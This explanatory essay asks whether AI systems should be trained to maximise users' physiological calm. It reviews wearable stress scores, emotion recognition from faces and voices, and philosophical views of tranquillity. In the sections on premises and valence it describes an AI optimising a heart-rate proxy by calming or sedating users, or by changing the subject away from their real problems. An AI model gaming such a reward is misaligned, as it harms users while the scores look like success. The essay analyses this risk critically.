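# Physiological calm as an objective for AI systems, and the case against it from wellbeing research

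## What it would mean to make calm an AI system's objective

Physiological calm is a bodily state of low arousal. Researchers and the makers of watches and rings usually infer it from a slow heart rate, low skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and high heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). An AI system has calm as its objective when its developers train or instruct it to produce this state in its users. A broader version of the objective is to make people feel better from moment to moment, as judged from sensors, faces, voices or words. Both versions depend on affective computing, the technology that estimates people's emotions from such signals. Whether either would serve people depends partly on psychology and partly on what happens to any measure once developers train a system to raise it.

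### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is what developers train or instruct an AI system to bring about. To instruct a system, a developer writes the objective into the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with the user's message. Training requires a number, called the reward, which the training procedure computes after the system acts. The procedure then adjusts the system's parameters so that actions with a high reward become more likely.

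For chat assistants, the number usually comes from people's preferences. Raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they like better, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Developers care about good help but reward a rater's choice as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about. The effects of advice on a person's life arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on signals available at every turn.

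A sensor offers just such a signal. Suppose a watch measures a wearer's heart rate variability, *H*, in the ten minutes after a reply, and her usual value is *H*₀. A developer could define the reward as

*r* = (*H* − *H*₀) / *H*₀

If her usual value is 40 milliseconds and she reaches 46, the reply's reward is 0.15. Calculating it doesn't require asking her anything or waiting a year to learn how things turned out. But the reward uses the number as a proxy for calm, and calm as a proxy for her life going well, and either proxy can fail.

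Engineers have already built rewards from bodily signals for other purposes. *Visceral Machines* (2018) added a model of human nervous system responses to a learning system's reward, and the system made fewer mistakes and learned from less experience. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) based its reward on the brain signals that people produce involuntarily when they notice an error. Both projects used the body's information about danger or error to improve a machine, whereas a calm reward would use similar methods to change the person.

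### How a bodily signal reaches an assistant

A language model works on text, so someone has to turn the signal into text. The crudest way is to paste in the numbers. *BALMS* (2026), a benchmark for language models on mental health data from sensors, reproduces a prompt that does this for a 48-year-old man. It lists fourteen values each for steps, calories, resting heart rate and sleep, though four of the sleep values are missing and one is more than eighteen hours. It also includes a mood rating of 3 out of 5, and the model has to give a stress level between 0 and 5.

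*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system built around an Oura ring. A server collects roughly 160 measurements a day, which the chatbot doesn't receive directly. A fixed procedure compares the day before each conversation with the average of all the wearer's earlier days. It writes one plain sentence per measurement giving the direction and size of the change, and labels changes under 5 percent stable. A language model then drafts a cautious interpretation of those sentences together with a summary of past conversations. The system also picks the eight most relevant changes and attaches a hint to each, such as to offer a body-calming step because heart or breathing patterns may reflect activation. All of this goes into the chatbot's prompt. The chatbot recommends one exercise at a time from a list of 48 taken from Dialectical Behavior Therapy, a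 psychotherapy that teaches concrete coping skills. The prompt instructs it to give priority to the person's own account when that account and the data disagree.

The ring data changed the replies. In a four-week study with 60 adults, 14.5 percent of the skills suggested by the chatbot with ring data were body-related, compared with 5.7 percent for a version that remembered only conversations. Perceived stress fell by 14.2 percent from baseline with the ring data and by 3.6 percent without it, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random. The ring data also describes whole days, so the chatbot could not have used it to learn how someone felt about its last sentence.

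In a faster setup, Morris Gellisch and Boris Burr sent heart data from a chest strap to a language model in real time, and the model adapted its responses, according to AlphaGalileo's *When Machines Learn to Feel*. Some assistants offer support before anyone asks for it. One from the University of Ottawa does this by combining heart rate, tone of speech and text, Popa (2026) reported in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*. Experts who tried a similar chatbot for *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) wanted it to explain what had triggered it, such as a rise in heart rate.

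All of this can be done outside a laboratory. ChatGPT Health, which helps people interpret their fitness-tracker data, reached Android phones in November 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). A few months earlier, one man had used Anthropic's Claude to combine his tracker's heart data with his work calendar and rank his colleagues by the spikes in his pulse during meetings. Sood (2026), in *Which coworker stresses you out most?*, called the method far from scientifically perfect.

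These conversational systems use the bodily signal as an input that the assistant takes into account, much as a friend notices that someone looks tired. Making calm the objective would mean using the signal to score the assistant. Arguments against scoring it this way don't necessarily apply to using the signal as an input.

### Valence and arousal

Affect is how a person feels at a given time. Psychologists commonly describe it on two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated body and mind are, from drowsy to agitated or excited. The standard model comes from Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). Russell had 36 students sort 28 feeling words into eight categories and used their choices to compute an angle for each word on a circle, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. The cosine of the angle gives the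 word's valence and the sine gives its arousal, each between −1 and 1.

| Feeling | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Angry | between 90° and 180° | unpleasant | high |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Calm and sadness both lie in the lower, low-arousal half of the circle, while excitement and anger lie in the upper half. A system that only lowers arousal therefore reduces excitement as well as anger, and it can succeed by leaving a person sad. "Tired", at 267.7°, would meet its objective better than "calm" because it is closer to the bottom of the circle. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* points out that hard interval training might raise arousal and pleasure together, so such a system could also discourage exercise that a person enjoys.

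The map also leaves things out. When 343 students rated their own feelings, two dimensions accounted for 45.8 percent of the variation in the ratings, and in an analysis with five dimensions, "angry" and "annoyed" formed a separate dimension. Russell (2003) later explained part of what is missing in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*. Core affect, his term for the blend of pleasure and arousal, need not be about anything. Anger is about something, such as a person or an insult, and two people at the same point on the circle may have entirely different problems to deal with. He reserves the term "affect regulation" for action aimed directly at changing core affect, regardless of what the feeling is about. A breathing exercise is affect regulation, and a reward for calm encourages little else.

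### Three different objectives

A developer who wants an assistant to be good for people could have any of three objectives in mind, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "wellbeing".

One way to make calm an AI system's objective is to have it lower the user's bodily arousal. The system then succeeds when the user's heart rate falls or their heart rate variability rises, so a user who dozes off would score very well.

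Another possible objective is to improve momentary affect, meaning how a person feels at the time of measurement. This objective depends on valence, or how pleasant the feeling is, so excitement counts as much as calm and sadness no longer counts as success.

The remaining objective is to improve the person's life. Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing in roughly this way, as longer-term functioning and outcomes, and their examples show how much it can differ from the other two. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy. An athlete straining for a personal record feels intense discomfort and pride. Conversely, someone can enjoy an evening of snacks and scrolling while knowing it does them no good.

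An example shows how the three objectives differ. A worker goes through her old payslips and discovers that her employer has underpaid her for years. Her heart is pounding. She asks an assistant that reads data from her watch what to do. The assistant could lead her through some slow breathing and suggest that she sleep on it, and the watch might well show an improvement within minutes. It could congratulate her on spotting the error and invite her to imagine spending the back pay, which would be pleasant but might keep her pulse high. Or it could help her calculate the shortfall, copy the payslips, and find out how far back a claim can reach and who handles it. This last reply may lead to weeks of worry and an ugly meeting with her manager, but it is the only one with much chance of getting her paid. A good adviser might still begin with the breathing, but the objectives differ on what should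 come next and which reply earns the reward.

### Who wants this

Few people defend physiological calm by name as an objective for AI systems. The most explicit statement is a promotional essay on the technology site HackerNoon, which proposes a loop in which sensors detect strain, the software responds with small changes of light, sound or workload, and "reinforcement signals grounded in physiology" teach it a "calm policy" for each user. Even this essay advises developers to aim for recovered heart rate variability together with maintained performance, and warns against treating every spike as a fault. Gauthier (2026), in *Homeostatic Alignment*, a self-published abstract that lists an AI model as co-author, proposes tying the training of AI systems to "real-time human wellbeing signals". Sellers promote smaller versions. The University of Arizona's *Precision Equanimity*, a licensing page,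 offers software that prompts a breathing exercise when heart rate variability drops below a threshold, and Stella's *Nervous System Regulation* advertises an assistant that detects agitation and suggests grounding exercises. Promotional pages like these are not evidence that the idea works.

Better-known figures speak of calm more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has compared using the company's planned device to sitting in a cabin by a lake and "enjoying the peace and calm" (Fortune, 2025). The designer Jony Ive, who is working on the device, said that devices should make people happy, "more peaceful, and less anxious" (Abdullahi, 2025, *Jony Ive*). The product is reportedly a screenless speaker due in 2027 (Kanchwala, *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*). These remarks are about how a product should feel to use, and a designer can want that without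 rewarding a system for lowering the user's pulse.

Scholars have mostly defended related ideas. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines learn to value human happiness as expressed in faces and voices, and the company Hume AI has worked on rewards drawn from emotional expression. *An Exploration of Machine Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Well-Being* describes a project that fed recognised emotions into a learning algorithm and tested it on simulated rewards. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that AI systems can align with people only if they model how human affect forms and its basis in the body. Their proposal centres on valence rather than calm, and they complain that computational models keep confusing valence with arousal. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer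 an optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term wellbeing, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for systems that support human flourishing. Both goals extend well beyond how someone feels at the moment.

Calm is still worth considering as an objective because it is convenient to measure. A developer who wants to improve people's lives needs a number to train the system on, and a watch can provide a physiological reading immediately, while regret or progress toward a goal takes months to become apparent.

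### The argument in four premises

None of these advocates gives a complete argument from a calm signal to a better life. The following reconstructs what such an argument would need.

1. The signal shows how the person feels.
2. Feeling calm or good from moment to moment is most of what makes a life go well.
3. The feelings that calm replaces do little that the person needs.
4. The first three premises stay true when a capable system works hard to raise the signal.

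If all four hold, an assistant that raises the signal improves its users' lives. The argument is about an objective the assistant pursues whatever the user came for. Someone who opens an app to practise slow breathing has chosen the goal herself, so the app can help her without relying on a theory of what makes a life good.

If premise 1 is false, the assistant may change the reading without changing how the person feels. Sennesh and Ramstead note that people may experience a raised heart rate as romantic attraction or as the effect of exercise, depending on what they believe. Similarly, the fast pulse that the underpaid worker's watch registers could come from fury, fear, or running up the stairs.

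Premise 2 moves from how a person feels to how well their life goes. Suppose the watch reads her perfectly and the assistant does calm her. That benefits her, but how much depends on how much of a good life consists in such moments. Psychologists distinguish experienced wellbeing, the quality of a person's feelings added up over time, from evaluative wellbeing, the person's own judgement of how their life is going. An objective can serve one and neglect the other. The phrase "calm or good" also groups together two different states. Someone who thinks that only pleasant feeling matters has no reason to prefer calm to joy, so anyone defending calm in particular has to claim more than that feeling good matters.

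Someone can accept all of that and still reject premise 3, that removing anger, fear or sadness does little harm. Even if calm is most of what the worker should want from life, her anger tonight might be what gets her the back pay, and with it many calmer evenings later. If anger, fear or sadness helps people in this way, removing it does harm that a reading taken ten minutes later cannot capture.

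Premise 4 is needed because evidence for the other three comes mostly from ordinary life, where nobody is optimising the signal. In those conditions, a steady heart may be evidence that someone is doing well. But a system trained to increase steadiness will find whatever raises the reading, including things that have nothing to do with wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues make this point about engagement and other stand-ins for wellbeing, arguing that training on them can produce appealing behaviour that misses the intended goal. If talk of payslips reliably speeds up the hearts of people like the worker, training on their heart data will favour replies that change the subject, even though no developer decided that she should drop her claim.

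## What sensors, faces and voices reveal about how a person feels

The case for a calm objective assumes that a signal shows how a person feels. That could be true of some feelings but not others. A watch might track arousal (how activated the body is) but not valence (whether the feeling is pleasant), and a camera might detect displeasure without separating anger from fear. Rewarding an assistant for calm requires measuring only arousal, while rewarding it for making people feel better requires measuring valence. Either way, the signal has to be right about one person at one moment, because that is when the system is rewarded. Much of the research reports averages over many people, which can be accurate even when most individual readings are not.

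### From pulse to stress score

A smartwatch detects heartbeats by shining light, usually green, into the skin and measuring how much returns. Blood absorbs green light, so the reading dips each time a heartbeat pushes more blood through the wrist. Software then measures the time between dips.

Suppose four gaps in a row last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds. They average 825, which gives a heart rate of about 73 beats a minute. For heart rate variability, a common method takes the differences between neighbouring gaps (40, −30 and 40), squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root:

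RMSSD = √[(40² + 30² + 40²) / 3] ≈ 37 milliseconds

RMSSD stands for "root mean square of successive differences". If the wearer becomes agitated, the gaps between her heartbeats might shrink to 620, 630, 622 and 631 milliseconds. Her heart rate is now 96 beats per minute and her RMSSD is only 9 milliseconds. Much of this change comes from the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. At rest, it does so more strongly at some points in each breath than at others, which makes the gaps uneven. When the body prepares for effort, the nerve's influence weakens, and the heart beats faster and more regularly. A real calculation uses minutes of heartbeats and leaves out those blurred by wrist movement.

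The last step turns these measurements into a score. Garmin's watches combine heart rate, heart rate variability and movement into a number from 0 to 100 every three minutes, with scores up to 25 labeled as rest and scores above 75 as high stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) report in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* that Firstbeat Technologies, the company behind the algorithm, has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. When they plotted the raw scores, they found an odd break at 25, the top of the resting range, with about 57 percent of all scores at or below it. They could only guess at the cause, but one possibility is that the makers did not want to tell customers too often that they were stressed. If so, a developer who used this score as a reward would be training an assistant partly on a decision about customer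 experience.

Things other than stress can affect the score. Exertion speeds up the heart, so the watch withholds a score when it detects exercise. But someone who has just run for a train and sat down may still have a racing heart after their wrist has stopped moving, which could produce a high score. Caffeine can also quicken the pulse, especially in people who rarely drink it. Illness can raise the score without the wearer noticing anything. Siepe and colleagues cite a study of people who wore the same Garmin model after a vaccination, in which heart rate and stress scores stayed high for some time even in people who reported no side effects.

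A racing heart might mean that you are "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused", as the psychologist Eiko Fried put it in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?*. When a watch reports stress in an excited wearer, it has measured her pulse correctly, and her body really is aroused, but stress is the wrong name for that arousal.

### Three months of watches and questions

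To learn whether a stress score matches what people feel, researchers have to ask them at the time, a method called experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. Siepe and colleagues used it with students in the Netherlands, who wore a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, the students used their phones to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each answer. After excluding students with too little data, they analyzed tiredness in 781 students, stress in 730 and sleep in 709.

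The researchers compared each student with that student's own average. When a student reported more stress than usual, the watch's score was barely higher than usual. Each additional point of reported stress was associated with a 0.49-point increase on the watch's 100-point scale, so a student who went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would be expected to score only about 3 points higher. By comparison, midday scores were almost 19 points higher than morning scores at the same level of reported stress. In a model that left out time of day, reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the score.

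The watch did somewhat better on tiredness and much better on sleep. The researchers compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery", an estimate of the wearer's remaining energy.

| Students' report | Watch's estimate | Change per extra point reported | Standardised association | Students with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress now | Stress score | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 | about 35% |
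| Tiredness now | Body battery | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 | about 17% |
| Quality of last night's sleep | Hours asleep | 20 minutes longer | 0.26 | about 6% |

A standardised association of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The last column is calculated from how much the link varied between students, assuming the variation follows a bell curve, as it does in the researchers' model. For roughly a third of students, a higher stress score went with feeling less stressed. An assistant that worked to lower the score would be relying on a measure that tends to move in the opposite direction to how stressed these students feel. It would have trouble identifying them in advance, because age, gender and symptoms of depression did not predict how closely a student's reports and scores agreed.

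The students' low stress might have hidden a real link. Their average rating was only 2.4 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. But each student's stress ratings varied almost as much as their sleep ratings, so a narrow range is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the two associations. The link with stress also stayed weak in every time window the researchers tried, from fifteen minutes to four hours, placed before, around and after each answer. The watch could still work better for panic attacks or severe distress, but researchers can't test that with a sample like this one.

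Watches can measure stress more easily in a laboratory, where people sit still and the experimenter decides when the stress begins. For *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues had 60 people alternate between rest and mentally stressful tasks while wearing the same model of Garmin watch and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity. Garmin's score differed between rest and stress, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they were. Plain heart rate had the strongest link with their answers. So a score can distinguish a demanding task from rest without showing how much the task bothers the person. Converting heartbeats into a stress score doesn't seem to add much information about how the person feels, and may lose some.

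A watch may have too few sensors. In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) gave twelve teams of researchers a much richer set of signals. The data came from 30 people in Germany who watched eight short videos chosen to amuse, frighten, bore or relax them. As they watched, they moved a joystick to show how pleasant and how energetic they felt, each on a 9-point scale. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, sweat, skin temperature and muscle activity, including in the muscles used to smile and frown. Each team built a model to predict the joystick's position from the sensor data.

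All the models beat random guessing. A model that ignores the body and always predicts the average rating was harder to beat, and the teams managed it in only 46 percent of cases. When they trained on one video for each emotion and had to predict reactions to another, only three of the twelve teams succeeded. The organisers then took three promising models and replaced the bodily signals with random noise. Predictions nearly always got worse, so the signals did carry some information about affect. But real signals improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on the 9-point scale.

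Thirty people is a small sample to train on, and many teams wanted more time, data or computing power, so better models are possible. The models' trouble with unfamiliar videos is more worrying for an assistant, because people bring it situations that its training data never contained.

### Do emotions have bodily signatures?

If anger had its own bodily pattern, a system with good enough sensors could distinguish an underpaid worker's anger from fear or from the effects of climbing stairs. Psychologists have disagreed for about a century about whether emotions have such patterns.

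Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked emotions in healthy adults and measured heart rate, breathing, sweating and similar responses. On the traditional view, each emotion has a "fingerprint", a bodily pattern that varies a little but remains recognisable. The rival view is that an emotion such as anger covers varied episodes, and that the body responds differently depending on whether the person is about to shout, cry or freeze. Emotions raised about 59 percent of the bodily measures, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal within each emotion, and the method of provoking it, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

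Defenders of bodily patterns argue that laboratories provoke feelings too weak to produce the full pattern, a view Siegel and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Robert Levenson. Looking at an upsetting photograph, for example, is milder than being cheated by an employer. Defenders also point to Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies, which *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises. In most of the studies of anger, heart rate rose and heart rate variability fell. This fits the functionalist view that emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems, since a body preparing to confront someone needs more blood flow.

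The reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Kreibig asked whether anger changes the body in a consistent direction, while Siegel and colleagues asked whether its pattern differs from those of other emotions. Anger could raise heart rate every time and still be impossible to identify from heart rate if fear raises it too. Kreibig's finding helps predict the pulse of someone known to be angry. An assistant connected to a watch would need to infer anger from the pulse, so Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis of 202 studies is more relevant.

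It does not count against measuring arousal, though, because Siegel and colleagues deliberately left the broader dimensions of pleasure and arousal for separate work. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, whereas heart rate and facial muscle activity follow valence. The claim about heart rate fits poorly with Fried's point that fear and excitement both speed it up. Perhaps the link with valence appears in controlled experiments but is obscured in daily life by the other causes of a fast pulse. In principle, a system could combine these sensors to tell pleasant arousal from unpleasant arousal. The teams in the competition run by Coles and colleagues had the heart, skin and facial measures to try this, but their gains were small.

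### Faces

Software that reads faces first identifies which muscles are moving, then infers an emotion from the movements. The first step works well on well-lit, posed photographs taken from the front, for which *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports over 90 percent agreement with human experts. Accuracy on everyday images was lower, below 83 percent in a 2017 contest with a million training pictures. Newer software probably identifies movements better, but inferring emotion from them is the weaker step.

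The review by Barrett and colleagues covers the six most studied emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). It relies on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that people made the expected face, such as a scowl in anger or a smile in happiness, in an average of 22 percent of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. Barrett told The Times that it was about 25 percent for scowling in anger (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). A camera system that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most cases.

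A system that watches for scowls would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they concentrate or feel confused. The worker adding up her old payslips might scowl at the arithmetic. How often this happens is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its supposed emotion. Smiles are also an unreliable guide to feeling. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the full smile, with raised cheeks, that many people take as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

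Even professional actors don't consistently use the expected facial expressions when they portray emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering thirteen emotions. The actors used moderately consistent and distinctive expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

The belief that each emotion has a standard facial expression comes largely from how researchers have tested it. In hundreds of experiments, people chose from a short list of emotion words to label posed faces, and they agreed fairly well. Agreement drops when participants can use their own words. People also describe scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled" when given a suitable story. Software trained on labels from a short list may therefore predict what raters call a face with high measured accuracy and still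 reveal little about how the person feels.

The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from a study of 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants reported what they felt, and both people and software coded their facial movements. Alan Cowen, who led the research, founded Hume AI, which presents the results on its website and has a commercial interest in them because its business is measuring emotional expression. Participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions of emotion, and their faces predicted at least 12 of these with statistically significant accuracy. The study's strengths are its size and the freedom it gave participants. It tested for any link between facial movement and feeling, instead of checking for six stock expressions, so it could find patterns that the older experiments would have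 missed. *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express*, a preprint, similarly reports that people who described the same experience had very similar average expressions across countries, sexes and ages.

However, an average expression can be consistent while individual faces remain hard to read. Imagine that in every country 30 percent of delighted people smile broadly, and so do 10 percent of bored people. The average delighted face would look much the same everywhere and clearly different from the average bored one, yet seven in ten delighted people would not be smiling broadly. The 45,231 reactions differed greatly between individuals, and statistically significant accuracy means only that predictions are better than chance. Both camps could therefore be right about their own data. Findings about averages would suit a company that wants to know whether a film amused its audience, but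 would be less useful to an assistant that has to read one person's face.

Functionalists add that a missing expression doesn't show that an emotion is vague or invented. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, whether an emotion evolved a visible display depends on how showing it to others helped and harmed our ancestors. Fear of a dangerous animal is worth showing to one's children, whereas envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression. This is a good defence of the reality of emotions, but it also implies that some feelings never show, which further limits what cameras can detect.

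Faces seem to convey valence more reliably than particular emotions. Researchers told 54 Hadza people, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, short stories about emotional events and asked them to pick the matching face. The participants did better than chance only when the right and wrong faces differed in pleasantness. This is somewhat encouraging for an assistant that aims to make people feel better, because it needs to know whether a feeling is pleasant but not which emotion it is. But the faces were posed, so the result concerns what observers see in deliberate expressions, and a person alone with a phone may not be making any.

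### Voices and words

Pitch, loudness and pace tend to rise when a speaker is worked up, so the voice is a plausible guide to arousal. It is harder to use for judging valence, since people shout in triumph as well as in rage. Tone is still useful to human listeners. Barrett and colleagues report that by 14 months, infants decide what to touch more by the tone of a caregiver's voice than by the caregiver's face or words. But these infants know the speaker well and can see what is going on, while software analysing a stranger's voice for the first time has neither advantage. European law bans most systems that infer emotions from voices, faces or other bodily data in workplaces and schools.

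Software that classifies emotion from speech also depends on labeled examples. If actors record the examples, the system learns how people perform anger, and if listeners label ordinary speech, it learns what sounds angry to others. Neither method guarantees that the system detects what the speaker feels, for the same reasons as with faces.

Unlike the other signals, words can show what a feeling is about. A language model that reads "They've underpaid me for three years" can work out that the writer's pounding heart probably isn't excitement. When someone writes "I'm furious", the assistant hardly needs a sensor. But people adapt what they write to their reader, typing "I'm fine" to end a conversation or exaggerating to be funny. Many messages to an assistant also contain no clue to how the writer feels, such as a request to convert a recipe to metric, which could come from someone who is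 grieving.

Some assistants, such as the one from the University of Ottawa, combine voice and text with heart rate. Combining signals can help if their errors differ. Having climbed the stairs an hour ago won't make a person sound agitated, and text can correct a misleading pulse. But the signals may also be wrong together. An excited person has a fast pulse and a loud voice, and if she also types in capitals, all three will look like distress.

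To test whether software can tell how people feel from their speech or messages, researchers could repeat what Siepe and colleagues did with watches. They would ask people several times a day how they feel, have the software judge what they said or wrote in the same half hour, and compare the answers with the software's judgments within each person. High accuracy on recordings labelled by other people doesn't show whether software can tell how the speaker feels.

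### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector far better than Garmin's would often raise false alarms, because most people are not stressed most of the time. If a person is stressed in 10 percent of moments, then 100 of every 1,000 moments are stressful. A detector that raises an alarm in 80 percent of stressful moments (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 80 percent of the others (its specificity) would catch 80 of those 100, but it would also raise an alarm in 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31 percent, would be right.

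If *p* is the share of moments that are stressful, the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as 80 percent accurate, but a device that never raised an alarm would be 90 percent accurate. Coles and colleagues were therefore right to compare their teams with a model that ignores the body. Raising both sensitivity and specificity to 95 percent would make 68 percent of the alarms correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the wearer is stressed. With sensitivity and specificity at the original 80 percent, 73 percent of alarms would be correct for someone who is stressed in 40 percent of moments. An alarm that is probably correct during a junior doctor's bad month would probably be wrong when the same doctor is on holiday.

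An assistant that offered a breathing exercise at every alarm would interrupt 180 moments that didn't call for one to reach 80 that might. The unneeded suggestions would be a nuisance, but the person could dismiss them. But if developers rewarded the assistant for reducing the number of alarms, more than two thirds of the alarms it could prevent would have nothing to do with stress.

Weeks of data would average out random errors, but many causes of a fast heart rate recur, so the errors they produce would not cancel out. If someone happily watches football every Saturday with her heart pounding, the system will raise false alarms every Saturday. More data would only strengthen the system's false inference that Saturdays are bad for her.

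### What better sensors could fix

Part of the problem is engineering. For a typical student in the study by Siepe and colleagues, about 42 percent of the watch's stress readings were missing or unusable. Better hardware could reduce that share. The researchers also expect that openly available algorithms would make such measurements more transparent and valid, and would at least remove the suspicion that the numbers reflect what customers like to see. Developers could fit a model to each wearer using a few weeks of their own answers, which could help with some of the people whose scores run opposite to their feelings. Location, calendar and motion data could help distinguish a run from an argument.

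Arousal is ambiguous even when measured perfectly. A flawless recording of a fan's heart in the last minute of a close match might still look like a recording of someone under stress. A heartbeat also doesn't show what a feeling is about. A system might learn from a worker's messages that she is angry with her employer, but data from her watch could only help it guess how angry she is.

Some of the disagreement between watch readings and people's own reports may come from different meanings of "stress" rather than from error. Siepe and colleagues discuss this as a "semantic gap". A physiologist may mean that a body has mobilised, while a student who says she is stressed may mean that she has three deadlines and doesn't know where to start. A person can be in either state without the other. Laboratory studies that induce stress have sometimes found little overlap between bodily responses and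 reported feelings, even with far better equipment than a watch.

Nearly every test described here treats what people report as the truth, which deserves some suspicion. To report a feeling, people have to notice it and put it into words, which is very hard for people with alexithymia. People can also have an emotion without being aware of it. The students answered a single question about stress, a word that covers several different things. In other areas, self-reports have done badly against instruments. For instance, people's estimates of how much they use digital media differ considerably from the logs on their devices, although the logs have faults too.

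Instruments can't simply take over as the standard for feelings, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a researcher looking for the bodily pattern of fear first has to know when people are afraid, and learns this by asking them, asking observers, or assuming that a snake or an electric shock will frighten them. If a company claims that a certain pattern of heartbeats means stress, its evidence is ultimately that other people with this pattern said they were stressed, or that someone assumed they were. That is a weak basis for telling a wearer that she is wrong about how she feels. Fried, whose field routinely calls wearable data objective, now says that "there's no such thing as objective data".

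Which standard to use depends on what the developer wants to bring about. If the objective is a calm body, self-report is the wrong standard and a chest strap is a better one. The watch may correctly detect arousal in someone who feels fine. That could be worth knowing, as it was after the vaccinations, and Siepe and colleagues suggest that sensor data may help predict later mental health because it captures something that people's reports leave out. If the objective is for people to feel better, their own reports are the nearest thing to a standard, despite their faults, and a sensor is useful to the extent that its readings match those reports or help explain why they differ.

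A practical drawback of asking people how they feel is that they often don't answer. The typical student left about a third of the questions unanswered at only four prompts a day, and an assistant that asked after every reply would soon get no answers. A sensor can take readings without asking, which explains its appeal to anyone who needs a reward at every turn. But that convenience doesn't make a pulse reading a better measure of whether the worker feels calmer than she did ten minutes ago.

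## How far calm belongs to a good life

Even a watch that measured calm perfectly would not show how much of a good life consists of calm. Some serious thinkers have held that almost all of it does.

### Tranquillity as the goal

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that its highest form is freedom from bodily pain and from mental disturbance, the second of which he called *ataraxia*. In his view, someone who has reached this state can vary her pleasure, with a feast or a triumph, but not increase it. This gives hedonists, who think that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings make a life good or bad for the person living it, a reason to rank calm above joy. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, objected that being without pain is the condition of someone asleep.

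Epicurus taught his students to seek peace of mind by keeping friends, living simply and studying nature until they saw that they had no reason to fear the gods or death. He did not recommend relaxation as the way to reach it, and a student who breathed slowly but still dreaded death would not have had it.

Buddhist writers describe equanimity as steadiness in the face of gain and loss, praise and blame. They teach it together with loving-kindness, compassion and joy in other people's good fortune. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, warned that equanimity has a "near enemy", indifference, which is easily mistaken for it. The two would also be hard to tell apart with a heart sensor.

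In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Haybron gives calm a large but limited place in happiness, which he treats as a person's whole emotional condition. He divides happiness into three components. Attunement is tranquillity in a broad sense, the state of someone who feels secure enough to let her guard down. Engagement is energy and absorption in what one is doing, and endorsement is joy or cheerfulness. An assistant that maximised attunement could leave a user serene but listless and joyless. Haybron also counts dispositions as part of happiness, such as how easily small things upset a person, and no single physiological reading can capture those.

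The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives a different argument for attending to the body. AI developers usually try to align systems with what people say or choose, but Miller points out that the body also regulates blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and much else without the brain's knowledge. These mechanisms have goals in the sense that a thermostat does, and an assistant that looked only at stated preferences would ignore them. One of Miller's examples is a girl with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat, even though her body is close to failing.

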